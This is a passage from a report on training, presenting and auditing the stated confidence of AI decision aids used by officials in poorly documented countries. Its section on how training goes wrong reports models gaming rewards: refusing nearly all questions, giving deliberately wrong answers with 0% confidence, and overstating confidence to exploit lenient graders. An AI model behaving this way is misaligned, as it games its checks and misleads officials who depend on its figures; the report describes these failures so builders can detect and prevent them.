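All of these rewards need known answers, which are most plentiful for well-documented countries. A training set drawn from published statistics could easily have 9,500 questions about such countries and 500 about countries like Chad. A model might state 70% confidence on every question and be right on 72% of the first group and 32% of the second. It would get 7,000 of the 10,000 right, so its confidence would be correct on average.

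Training would do little to fix this. Under the squared-error reward, the model's average score is 0.490. If it learned to state 72% for the first group and 32% for the second, the score would rise only to 0.498. An error of 38 percentage points about Chad barely affects the score because so few questions concern Chad.

The questions about Chad would also be unrepresentative. Each needs a published answer, so they would cover only the topics and years that some survey reached, while officials often ask about others. With only a few hundred questions, the model may also see each one many times and memorise the answers. Training would then reward it for high confidence in answers about Chad, although it had learned nothing about the figures outside the training set.

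Long training may make calibration worse. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that image and language models were best calibrated early in training. After that, accuracy rose only slightly while expected calibration error grew. They save a copy of the model from that early stage and penalise later versions for departing from its probabilities. With a small set of training questions about poorly documented countries, calibration could peak very early.

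### Remedies for missing answers

The most direct remedy is to balance the training questions by country. If half of the questions in the example concerned countries like Chad, the average penalty for the same errors in confidence would be 0.072 instead of 0.008, so training would push the model much harder to correct them. Afolabi and colleagues' set of roughly 6,500 questions on 54 African countries shows that a builder can collect such material automatically. Damani and colleagues used about three times as many questions. Balancing confidence training by country is still only a proposal. In the nearest test, Jones and colleagues found that abstention by classifiers helped every group after training had made accuracy similar across groups.

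A builder might instead choose a reward that favours underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards, and models trained with them tended to be underconfident. But such a reward also lowers a model's confidence about well-documented countries, where officials don't need the extra caution.

Another remedy is to include training questions about statistics that nobody has collected. This is untested, but researchers have tried the approach with other kinds of unanswerable question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline first and then to identify the missing information or ask for it, as a useful refusal to an official should. The reinforcement-learning stage takes only about 20 hours on a single data-centre processor, so a statistics office with technical staff could attempt this kind of training.

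If every unanswerable question concerned a poor country, the model could learn to decline whenever it saw the word "Chad". A builder should therefore pair questions, such as one about a district's stunting rate in a year with a survey and one about the same district's rate in a year without. Both should ask for the published figure. None exists for the year without a survey, so the software can safely mark any number as wrong. If the question asked for the true rate, a sensible estimate might be right, and nobody could score it.

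Builders of wealth maps test accuracy by holding out whole countries from training. Doing the same when training a chatbot to state its confidence would show whether the training carries over to places it did not cover, though this is only a proposal. The builder could also use the held-out countries to decide when to stop training, instead of the ordinary validation questions that Xie and colleagues use to choose an early copy of their model. Any country used this way can no longer serve as an independent test.

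The last proposal is to base the model's rewards on new survey results. Before a survey's release, the builder asks the model to predict the figures and records its answers and confidence. After the release, software scores both against the published figures. The figures can't have been in the model's training text, so it can't answer from memory alone. The questions also concern current conditions in a country that lacked recent data until the survey.

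New surveys are rare, however. One survey may supply a hundred figures, but a drought or a war can move many of them in the same direction, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate surveys would. The software must also allow for sampling error, or it will penalize the model for errors in the survey. These rewards could correct a model over years but could not calibrate it for a country before its first use there.

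### How training goes wrong

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to refuse every question when answering them all would lose points on average. Questions about African statistics easily meet that condition. Claude Opus 5 got 26% of them right, so even with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would average 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 points by answering them all.

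An ideal learner would decline only the questions it is likely to get wrong. In practice, losing points on many questions reduces the model's general tendency to answer, even when it knows the answer. As that tendency nears zero, the model almost never tries an answer, so it has little chance to learn that some answers would earn points. Developers usually add a second penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, but the effect of that penalty weakens at the same rate.

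Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked 500 questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

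The average score can mislead a builder because it rises towards zero as the model refuses more often. More useful signs are the share of questions the model answers and its accuracy when it has to answer. The size of the penalty may also not have the intended effect. A common training method rescales the scores within each group of attempts. Once most attempts are refusals, this makes any penalty act like a penalty of 1, so a builder who wanted a threshold of 82% would get 50%.

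It is less clear how often this happens outside such experiments. Che and colleagues chose their training questions so that answering everything would lose points, and the model signalled refusal with its first word. Other researchers have used a penalty of 1 without a collapse, perhaps because their models could answer enough of the questions. But *KARL* (2026) found that a fixed penalty of 1 pushed models towards abstention early in training and held back their accuracy.

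The remedy is to make the model answer every training question and state its confidence, and to apply a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. Che and colleagues add that the reward for being right should weigh more than the squared error. With this training, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% with 94% accuracy, though in a single run. In both cases, the confidence was read from the model's internal state instead of its text, and the questions were trivia of the same kind as in training. The results are therefore weak evidence about the percentages a chatbot writes, or about questions on unfamiliar countries.

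A model can also fail by stating roughly the same confidence for every answer. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, the model trained on the ordinary score stated between 85% and 100% confidence on all questions. On the common-sense set, its accuracy happened to fall in that range, at 91%, so its ECE was only 0.09, better than that of the model trained for calibration. But its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A builder can also compare confidence between countries where accuracy differs. If a model is right about Morocco twice as often as about Chad but states about 90% for both, it has learned to state that figure regardless of how likely it is to be right.

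A badly designed reward can encourage deliberate errors. If the reward measures only calibration, a model that gives an empty answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero along with expected calibration error (ECE) for this reason. Adding a point for each right answer does not always prevent it. If the reward uses the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared gap between confidence and outcome, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, scores −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores nearly 0.

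In a simple guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic reward learned to give an invalid answer almost every time. Damani and colleagues found no such collapse on ordinary questions, but Tan and colleagues later found that models gave invalid answers selectively on realistic question sets. When this happens, accuracy drops as calibration improves, and many answers have a stated confidence at or near 0%. A builder could easily miss these signs on questions about Chad, where they would expect low accuracy and low confidence anyway.

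Finally, grading errors can teach a model to overstate its confidence. Developers often use another language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. A vague answer such as "probably between 25% and 40%, depending on the source" may also pass. If a model is right 40% of the time and the grader also passes a tenth of its wrong answers, 46% of its answers will be marked right, so the model scores best by stating 46% confidence. If the grader also lacks the figures for obscure countries and therefore passes more wrong answers about them, the overstatement will be greatest for those countries.

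The signs of this problem are that answers grow longer and vaguer during training, and that the grader's marks differ from a person's marks on the same answers. For questions about statistics, the builder can easily avoid the problem by requiring a single number with a unit and a year, and using ordinary software to check whether it falls within a fixed margin of the published figure.

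## Wording and presenting uncertainty for officials

Suppose a well-trained AI decision aid gives a remote locality a 30% chance of needing relief, and the ministry's threshold for sending relief is 20%. The official should send relief, but she may read 30% as "probably not" and hold back. The figure helps only if she chooses differently than she would have at 10%. Much of the research on how officials read uncertain figures concerns the results of aid programmes, so developers have to judge how far it applies to advice from AI.

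### How officials read confidence intervals

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments at workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank bring governments and researchers together to plan evaluations. The workshops took place between 2017 and 2019 in Mexico City, Lagos, Lisbon, Dakar and Washington. Interviewers could work only during breaks, and about a third of eligible attendees took part (162 of 526 by one count in the paper, 180 of 552 by another). Video calls and interviews with passers-by at the two banks' headquarters brought the total to 400 participants. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners (staff of the banks and aid agencies).

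Each participant first guessed how much a programme, such as cash payments to families with children in school, would raise enrolment from 90%. They did this by assigning probabilities to a set of possible effects. They then saw two invented study results with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and assigned probabilities again.

By Bayes' rule, they should have given more weight to whichever was more precise, their first guess or the result, as small-area estimation does. A person whose first guess is typically off by 2 points should move 80% of the way towards a result that is typically off by 1 point, but only 20% of the way towards one that is typically off by 4.

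Participants distinguished between precise and imprecise results much less than a Bayesian would, and they shifted their beliefs further towards good news than towards bad. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of these habits on someone who read six new studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. That person's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points of a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs. The evidence on precision is weaker than the evidence on good news, because the direct comparison of wide with narrow intervals was statistically significant in only one of three versions.

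Policymakers, practitioners and researchers did not clearly differ in either habit, but their initial beliefs differed. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in those expectations, even though they knew less about the programmes.

Officials could neglect an aid's range in the same way. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the ranges given with AI forecasts of programme effects have roughly their stated coverage and are wider for effects that are harder to predict. An official who treats wide and narrow ranges alike loses that information.

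Vivalt and Coville also looked for better ways to show precision. In a warm-up question about temperature, some participants saw the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the values, as well as the confidence interval. These participants closed about 8 percentage points more of the gap between their first guess and the data. The researchers do not claim that this made their judgement more accurate.

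They tested sample sizes on a different group, 877 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision. The table shows their average bids for the most and least precise results, and what a Bayesian with the same beliefs would have bid.

| Information about precision | Most precise result | Least precise result |
|---|---|---|
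| Bayesian's bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Workers who saw the sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Workers who saw the 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |

When the workers saw intervals, their bids varied about a seventh as much as they should have, compared with about a third when they saw sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval from the same data, although both convey the same precision. A builder should use the same confidence level for all the ranges an aid shows, because readers may not adjust when the level changes.

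Sample size is harder to report for an AI model than for a survey. A model may be trained on 70,000 neighbourhoods, none of them in the official's province, so reporting the total would make the estimate look far better supported than it is. The closest equivalent is the number and date of local labels, for example "9 localities surveyed in this region, all in 2014". It is unclear whether officials would respond to that wording as the online workers did to sample sizes.

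### Local evidence and easier arithmetic

Policymakers give great weight to local evidence. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) asked 172 policymakers and practitioners to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes. Most took part at workshops in Athens, Marrakesh, Bangkok, Dar es Salaam and Washington. Each programme came with a study that found enrolment rose by 0, 5 or 10 points. The studies also differed in method, location and precision, and a local expert had recommended some of the programmes.

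Policymakers would accept an estimated effect 6.4 points smaller if the study came from their own country instead of another region. They would give up 5.4 points for a local expert's recommendation, though that result was only marginally significant. Both figures are larger than the median effect of 36 real cash-transfer programmes, which was 5.1 points. Policymakers would give up only 1.4 points for an interval of ±1 instead of ±10, and this result could be due to chance. Practitioners would give up 6.2 points for the same gain in precision. Policymakers therefore appear to give little weight to uncertainty, even though a programme with an estimated effect of 5 ± 10 may well have no effect.

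The choices were hypothetical, and people who attend evaluation workshops probably care more about evidence than their colleagues do. Still, the results suggest that AI maps could mislead officials, because a map with a figure for every district looks like local evidence even where every label came from somewhere else. An aid should print where its labels came from next to the estimate. The ministry can also use the district officer's knowledge, but should ask for her view before she sees the aid's figure, since people who have seen AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know.

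Officials also struggle to turn evidence into a decision. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, recruited high-ranking US federal employees from 22 agencies. The barriers to using evidence that these employees named most often were being unsure how to act on it and having difficulty interpreting recommendations. In the experiment, they read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or an intermediate one.

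Doubling a programme's impact raised the cost that the employees would accept by only about 26% (an elasticity of 0.33). Two simple tools made their valuations more responsive to impact. One converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, which added 0.20 to the elasticity, so doubling the impact raised valuations by about 44%. The other showed two similar programmes side by side, which added 0.26 and brought the increase to about 51%. The employees could have worked out the yearly cost per person themselves, so difficulty with the arithmetic explains at least part of the weak response.

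The lesson about arithmetic seems likely to carry over, although neither tool concerned uncertainty or AI and the employees work in a country with plentiful statistics. A relief official has to compare a probability with a threshold that depends on two costs, and the aid can make that comparison for her. It can also list localities side by side, so that she can see when one 30% estimate is based on a survey from last year and another is for a locality last surveyed in 2014.

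### How people respond to an AI's confidence

Studies of how officials respond to an AI's confidence are scarce, especially from low-income countries. One of the closest, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), gave 16 senior British officials invented AI output about a threat to an election. The officials examined it much more critically than they would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect events than to identify causes, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret themselves. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The group was small and knew researchers were watching.

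A much larger experiment found that experts largely ignored differences in an AI score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective US university on 19,545 applications. They built two equally accurate models and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer saw. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the higher score.

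These officers saw a score with no measure of its uncertainty, but they also had essays, grades and recommendation letters. An official deciding about a remote locality may have little besides the aid's figure, so it could influence her much more. Scores can sway even experts who have other evidence. Lee and colleagues cite a study of judges in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although the judges made allowances for young defendants and relied on the scores less over time.

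Showing an AI's confidence often has only a modest effect on people's choices. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions together with an AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, though this effect depended substantially on the quality of its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were only slightly surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). More detailed uncertainty information may not help much either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single words, for relations within an answer and for the whole answer, and found that people's confidence in the model's answers was about the same in each case.

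An AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. For most of them, their confidence became a worse guide to how often they were right. An overconfident aid might therefore make officials too sure of themselves even in districts they assess without it.

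People who are sure of their answer pay less attention to advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. That analysis was exploratory and had only 27 participants. If the pattern holds for officials, an aid would influence the most confident officials least, and the workshop experiments suggest that policymakers can be very confident about programmes they don't know well.

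General warnings do not seem to help people decide when to rely on a model. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk lowered people's trust in health information from language models but did not make them more confident about deciding when to use the models. A standard warning such as "AI output may contain errors" applies equally to good and bad estimates. A useful warning would describe what is wrong with the particular estimate the official is reading.

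### Numbers, words, charts and action categories

A single estimate is easy to compare with other figures, but readers tend to treat it as more certain than it is. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues showed inflation forecasts in different formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, such as economists and financial journalists. When the forecast was a single line, which contained no information about uncertainty, half of the public participants thought it showed little uncertainty.

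Adding a range makes readers aware of uncertainty, but they may not notice how much there is. In an experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020), people read a British unemployment figure with a range around it. Halving or doubling the range's width made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. The researchers suggest that people had nothing to compare the range with. An official can compare the range with her action threshold, so the aid should show both together.

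Words can be even less informative. Adding "estimated" before a number did not make readers think it was less certain. People also differ widely in the probability they attach to words such as "likely". British intelligence analysts reduce this problem with a standard set of terms, the Probability Yardstick. Hughes and colleagues recommend standard terms for the limitations of AI as well.

A fixed scale can still mislead an official whose threshold for acting is low. Suppose a ministry defines "unlikely" as 25% to 35%. The aid would then describe a locality with a 30% chance of need as "unlikely to need relief", even though that chance is high enough to justify sending relief. The usual word for "unlikely" in another language may also suggest a different probability. A ministry that works in several languages should define the scale in numbers, print the number beside the word, and ask staff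 in each language what probability the word suggests to them.

Charts can convey more, if people know how to read them. A fan chart shows a forecast as a line with shaded bands around it. McMahon and colleagues tested one with a dark band for 70% of outcomes and a lighter band extending to 90%, asking people how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range. About half of the public answered correctly from the fan chart and 42% from a box-and-whisker plot, but only 17% did from a plain range, though some of the answers marked wrong for the plain range were understandable. About 80% of experts could read the fan chart. The public rated a speedometer-like dial the hardest to understand, although they read it about as accurately as the box-and-whisker plot.

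Fan charts suit forecasts over time, such as the number of people who will be short of food in each of the next six months. For a single decision about one locality, a horizontal bar with a mark at the action threshold would be simpler. Neither is much use to an official who gets the advice by text message.

An action category such as "send relief" is the quickest to use, but it suits only people who face the same costs. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the start of the rains to 38 million farmers in 2025. The paper proves that well-calibrated probabilities lead to better outcomes than a fixed message based on them, provided that readers understand the probabilities. For example, a 30% chance that early rains will stop again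 may be too risky for a farmer who depends on the crop, but acceptable to one with another income. The researchers used focus groups to find wording that farmers understood.

A message should also account for what its readers already know. In one Indian region, the rains have a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June, based on average dates from past years. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%. A farmer who believed the 9% would be worse off than one who had no forecast but saw that the fields were still dry. Similarly, an aid that ignores a district officer's report of empty markets may leave an official less well informed than before.

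The table compares the formats for a locality with a 30% chance of needing relief, where the evidence allows anything from 10% to 50%.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 3 in 10 | Anyone can compare it with their own threshold | Hides how well supported it is |
| Range | Between 1 in 10 and 5 in 10 | Shows whether the evidence settles the decision | Readers often overlook the width |
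| Word with a fixed meaning | "Unlikely (25% to 35%)" | Easy to say in a meeting | Can suggest the wrong action when the threshold is low |
| Chart | Bar from 10% to 50%, with a mark at 20% | Shows the range and the threshold together | Takes practice and a screen or paper |
| Action category | "Survey first" | Needs no arithmetic | Fits one ministry's costs only |

Each format has different weaknesses, so a good message combines them. It can open with the recommended action for this ministry, then give the number, the range and the threshold, which another agency could use with its own costs.

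### Lost influence and delay

Advisers often worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues report that scientists, journalists and doctors avoid mentioning uncertainty for similar reasons, and that some researchers think disclosing it does more harm than good. Another worry is that an official who hears about doubt will delay the decision.

Van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty about a number affects trust, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. In the online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. A sentence saying that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment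 rate of 3.9% either alone or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians who produced it.

An adviser who wants to keep readers' trust should therefore give a numerical range rather than a vague caveat. But this evidence comes mostly from familiar official statistics with fairly narrow ranges, and the readers did not have to make any decisions. A range of 10% to 50% from an unfamiliar AI model could reduce trust more. Some of that loss would be justified, because an estimate with no recent local labels deserves less trust than one based on a new survey.

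Showing uncertainty can also protect an adviser's reputation after a mistake. In a second experiment, McMahon and colleagues had British participants predict inflation after seeing a central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart. At first, the line group's predictions were closer to the bank's forecast by 0.03 percentage points. The researchers then revealed the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast. The most damaging errors were large misses in which inflation moved up and away from the bank's longer-term forecast. After these, the fan-chart group's predictions were 0.25 points closer to that forecast than the line group's. Once the bank issued a new forecast, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

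None of the officials and experts interviewed would have renewed Malawi's drought insurance after the model's count, given as a single figure, proved badly wrong. A range might not have saved the model's reputation, because the error was so large that the range would probably have missed the true count too.

The evidence on delay is more mixed. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Some saw results for cash transfers with intervals of ±5 points, while others saw intervals of ±2. The wider intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7. So officials and their advisers respond to imprecision when they allocate money, even if they respond too little when they revise their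 beliefs. The senior officials in the British exercise likewise saw AI output as a reason to investigate further, but not as a sufficient basis for high-stakes action.

Paying for more research can be the right response to weak evidence if the results arrive in time. But a message that mentions doubt without describing the consequences of waiting can lead to harmful delay. A builder can reduce that risk by stating when the ministry must decide and what it should do if no new evidence has arrived by then. When every estimate in the range supports the same action, the message should say that more evidence would not change the choice.

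### One message, written badly and well

The examples below are for Locality 212, one of the ministry's remote localities. If costs are in thousands of dollars, relief costs $20,000, failing to help a locality in need loses $100,000, and a survey costs $10,000. A poor message might read:

> Based on AI analysis, Locality 212 is unlikely to need assistance now. The model's accuracy is 87%, and its estimates may be wrong.

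An official would probably hold back, wrongly. The word "unlikely" doesn't tell her that the chance of need is 30%, well above the threshold. She may read the 87% as the chance that this answer is right, but it is the share of correct classifications in a test mostly on well-documented districts. The last sentence could lower her trust in the estimate, but it gives her no way to tell whether this estimate is less reliable than others. The message also leaves out the date of the evidence and how she could improve on it.

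A better message would be:

> In Locality 212, survey first if results can arrive by 14 March. Otherwise, send relief now. About 3 in 10 localities like this one need relief, but the true figure could be as low as 1 in 10 or as high as 5 in 10. Relief is worth sending above 2 in 10, so this range does not settle the decision. Sending relief costs $20,000. Surveying first costs about $16,000 on average, including any relief needed. After 14 March the road may close. This estimate uses rainfall and satellite images from this season. The model is based mainly on 2023–2025 surveys of 310 localities in other districts, the nearest 140 km away. The latest survey in this region covered 9 localities in 2014. Nobody has checked the estimate here. Before deciding, ask the district officer about anything the images can't show, such as donated roofs or empty markets. To arrange a survey, call the provincial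 food office.

The range comes from testing the model on districts left out of its training. Among localities where the model's estimate was about 30%, the share in need was 10% in one district and 50% in another. The message uses "in 10" throughout, so the official can compare the estimate, the range and the threshold without converting anything.

Across that range, the recommended action, surveying first, costs at most $2,000 more on average than the cheapest alternative. Its average cost is $10,000 plus $20,000 times the chance of need, or between $12,000 and $20,000. If a survey is impossible, sending relief at once is the safer choice, because it could cost up to $10,000 more than holding back, while holding back could cost up to $30,000 more than sending relief. The best estimate also supports sending relief.

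A different range of the same width can change the advice. If the range ran from 5 in 10 to 9 in 10, the first line should be "Send relief now". The ministry still would not know the true figure, but a survey would not save more than it cost at any point in that range.

The message describes its evidence instead of just citing it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim. An official who saw only "Source: household food survey, 2014" might assume that the survey covered Locality 212.

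Details such as the model's test results belong in an annex. Hughes and colleagues recommend a summary that anyone can understand, with technical information available on request. The ministry could use the region's support record as the annex, which would let staff with statistical training check the estimate and keep the message short for everyone else.

A ministry can test the wording before using it by showing staff messages about invented localities where 1, 3 or 7 in 10 need relief. With these costs, and time for a survey, the right choices are to hold back, survey and send relief, respectively. If staff make the same choice for all three, the wording has failed, however much they say they like it. Aitken and colleagues also recommend measuring whether people change their decisions, because a single season's results depend on many other things. That test works only if staff understand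 the forecast, so the ministry should also ask them to explain in their own words what "3 in 10" means.

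## Checking the stated confidence before and during use

The message about Locality 212 had to include a statement that nobody had checked the decision aid's estimate there. In an audit, interviewers measure need in a random sample of the localities where the ministry will use the decision aid, and an auditor compares the results with its output. Tests from elsewhere are a poor substitute, and more training data doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model's expected calibration error was highest with a tenth of the training data, at 9.6%, and lowest with a fifth, at 4.1%. The paper recommends a check on held-out data from the place of use.

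### Fixing the claim in advance

An aid's output implies many claims, and an auditor who tests all of them will find some that pass by luck. The ministry should therefore write down one main claim, such as "In remote localities where the aid gives an estimate, its 90% ranges contain the measured share of households short of food at least 90% of the time." It should also record the aid's version, its cut-offs and the result that would end its use. The vendor should hand over predictions for all 400 remote localities before interviewers leave, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a similar precaution in medicine, where researchers chose a cut-off of 0.45 on internal data and locked it before analysing any external data.

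Malawi's health ministry set a pass mark when it checked which HIV clinics kept poor records. According to *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, it defined good records as at least 95% agreement between treatment cards and the clinic's register, and poor records as 85% or less. It accepted a 10% risk of misjudging a good clinic and a 5% risk of misjudging a poor one. To stay within those risks, it needed a sample of 76 cards and rated a clinic as poor if it found seven or more discrepancies. The method, lot quality assurance sampling, comes from factory inspection. *Improved assessment of mass drug administration and health district management performance* describes its use in Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo to find areas that drug campaigns had missed.

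### Drawing the sample

The auditor should choose localities at random from a full list, including those the aid cleared and those where it declined to answer. The aid clears a locality when it estimates the chance of need to be below the 20% action threshold. The ministry then sends nothing, so no relief team is there to notice if the aid was wrong.

In the ministry's support record, the decision aid gives estimates for 220 remote localities, which its main claim covers, and none for the other 180. The ministry can use a small extra sample from the 180 to check the default of sending them relief, which assumes that 40% need it. If 8 of 20 sampled localities need relief, the 95% range for the true rate is 22% to 61%. That whole range is above the action threshold, so the default stands.

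The auditor can sample some groups more heavily, provided they correct for it when calculating the overall figures. If interviewers visit half of the cleared localities but only a quarter of the others, each label from those other localities counts double in the overall figures.

Localities that interviewers cannot reach should stay in the sample as missing, because replacing them with easier ones would bias the result towards places near roads. Suppose interviewers reach 70 of 79 sampled localities, and the aid's range misses the truth in 8 of those 70. The total number of misses could then be anything from 8 to 17, and the ministry should see both figures. Fieldwork problems of this kind are common. In *Performance of the Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Method Compared to Surveillance*, most field supervisors in Bangladesh could follow the method, but they reported inaccurate household counts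 and difficulty choosing respondents, and two of the 17 supervisors did not use it for lack of time.

### How many labels the test needs

If an aid's ranges have a true coverage of 90%, they will usually contain 41 to 49 of 50 independent labels (82% to 98%). An observed coverage of 84% is therefore weak evidence that the true coverage is below 90%.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for telling two rates apart. Here the rates are a miss rate of 10%, as claimed, and one of 20%, which the ministry would not accept. For a 5% risk of failing a good aid and an 80% chance of catching a bad one, the number of labels is

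N = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69.

NIST also gives a correction for small samples, which adds 10 labels and brings the total to 79. The correction is worth making because the exact chance of catching the bad aid is 77% with 70 labels and 82% with 79.

This test is lenient, since a bad aid still passes 18% of the time. A more cautious ministry can use the same 79 labels with two limits.

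| True coverage | 9 misses or fewer: continue | 10 to 12 misses: restrict use and collect more labels | 13 misses or more: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 85% | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| 80% | 3% | 15% | 82% |

The ministry should fix the size of any second sample in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding labels until the aid passes will eventually pass a bad aid. Stopping use of the aid means withdrawing its estimates and using the default instead. The ministry can use the labels from a failed audit to help widen the ranges, but it needs new labels to test the new ranges.

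The same calculation applies to the localities the aid clears. If their average stated probability is 10%, 79 labels from them are enough to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 20%, at which clearing them no longer saves money.

All of this assumes that the labels are independent. Interviewers usually visit groups of neighbouring places to save on travel. In a draft survey handbook, the UN Statistics Division describes this practice as necessary to limit costs but damaging to reliability. The standard measure of the lost reliability is the design effect, which AGRODEP's *Design Effects* (2012) defines as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of m places whose errors have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Groups of six with a correlation of 0.2 give a design effect of 2, so the ministry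 needs 158 labels instead of 79. The correlation would be higher where one cause of error, such as donated metal roofs, affects a whole district.

At 10 per survey, an audit with 79 labels costs 790 and one with 158 costs 1,580. An aid that gives all 400 remote localities a 10% chance of need when the true figure is 35% costs the ministry 6,000. If an audit would catch that error, the smaller audit is worth its cost when the chance of the error is above about 13%, and the larger one when it is above about 26%. Both thresholds are too high, because the ministry also learns from each survey what to do in that locality.

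### Results by region and language

A passing average can hide a failing region, but few ministries can afford 79 labels in every region. Some health surveys use much smaller samples. *Sociodemographic and health-related factors associated with exclusive breastfeeding* used a survey that divided each of 77 Ugandan districts into five to seven areas and visited 19 or 24 villages in each area. If an auditor checked 19 labels per region and flagged any region with five or more misses, they would flag a region with 60% coverage 93% of the time, but one with 80% coverage only 33% of the time. A sample this small can identify regions where coverage is very low, but a pass doesn't show that the ranges are reliable.

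With ten regions, there is a 30% chance that at least one will reach the limit by bad luck even though the aid's stated confidence is sound there. A region that reaches the limit should therefore get more labels first, and the aid's estimates should stay on hold until they arrive.

The usual formula for error bars, based on the normal distribution, can give ranges that are too narrow for small samples. When all 19 labels are hits, it gives a range of zero width, as though coverage were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 19 hits out of 19, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 100%.

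For a chatbot, the auditor samples questions instead of places. The best source is the log of questions officials have asked, including those the chatbot declined. The statistics office finds the true answers, if possible from tables it has not yet published, and translators put each question into every working language. The report should give the error rate and the share of questions answered for each language, because a chatbot can have the same error rate in two languages but answer fewer questions in one of them.

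An auditor who samples from all cases together needs many more labels to test a language or region with few cases. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, calculates that a group making up 5% of the population requires 20 times as many labels this way. Sampling each group separately avoids most of the extra labelling.

### Which measure answers which question

Once the labels have been collected, an auditor can compute several scores, which can conflict. The table shows four invented aids applied to the same 100 localities, 30 of which need relief. Aid A gives every locality a 30% chance of needing relief. The other three divide the localities into a low group of 60, of which 6 need relief, and a high group of 40, of which 24 do. These three aids differ only in the probabilities they state.

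| Aid | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Loss at the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% everywhere | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| B | 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1,400 |
| C | 25% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 2,000 |
| D | 5% and 90% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1,400 |

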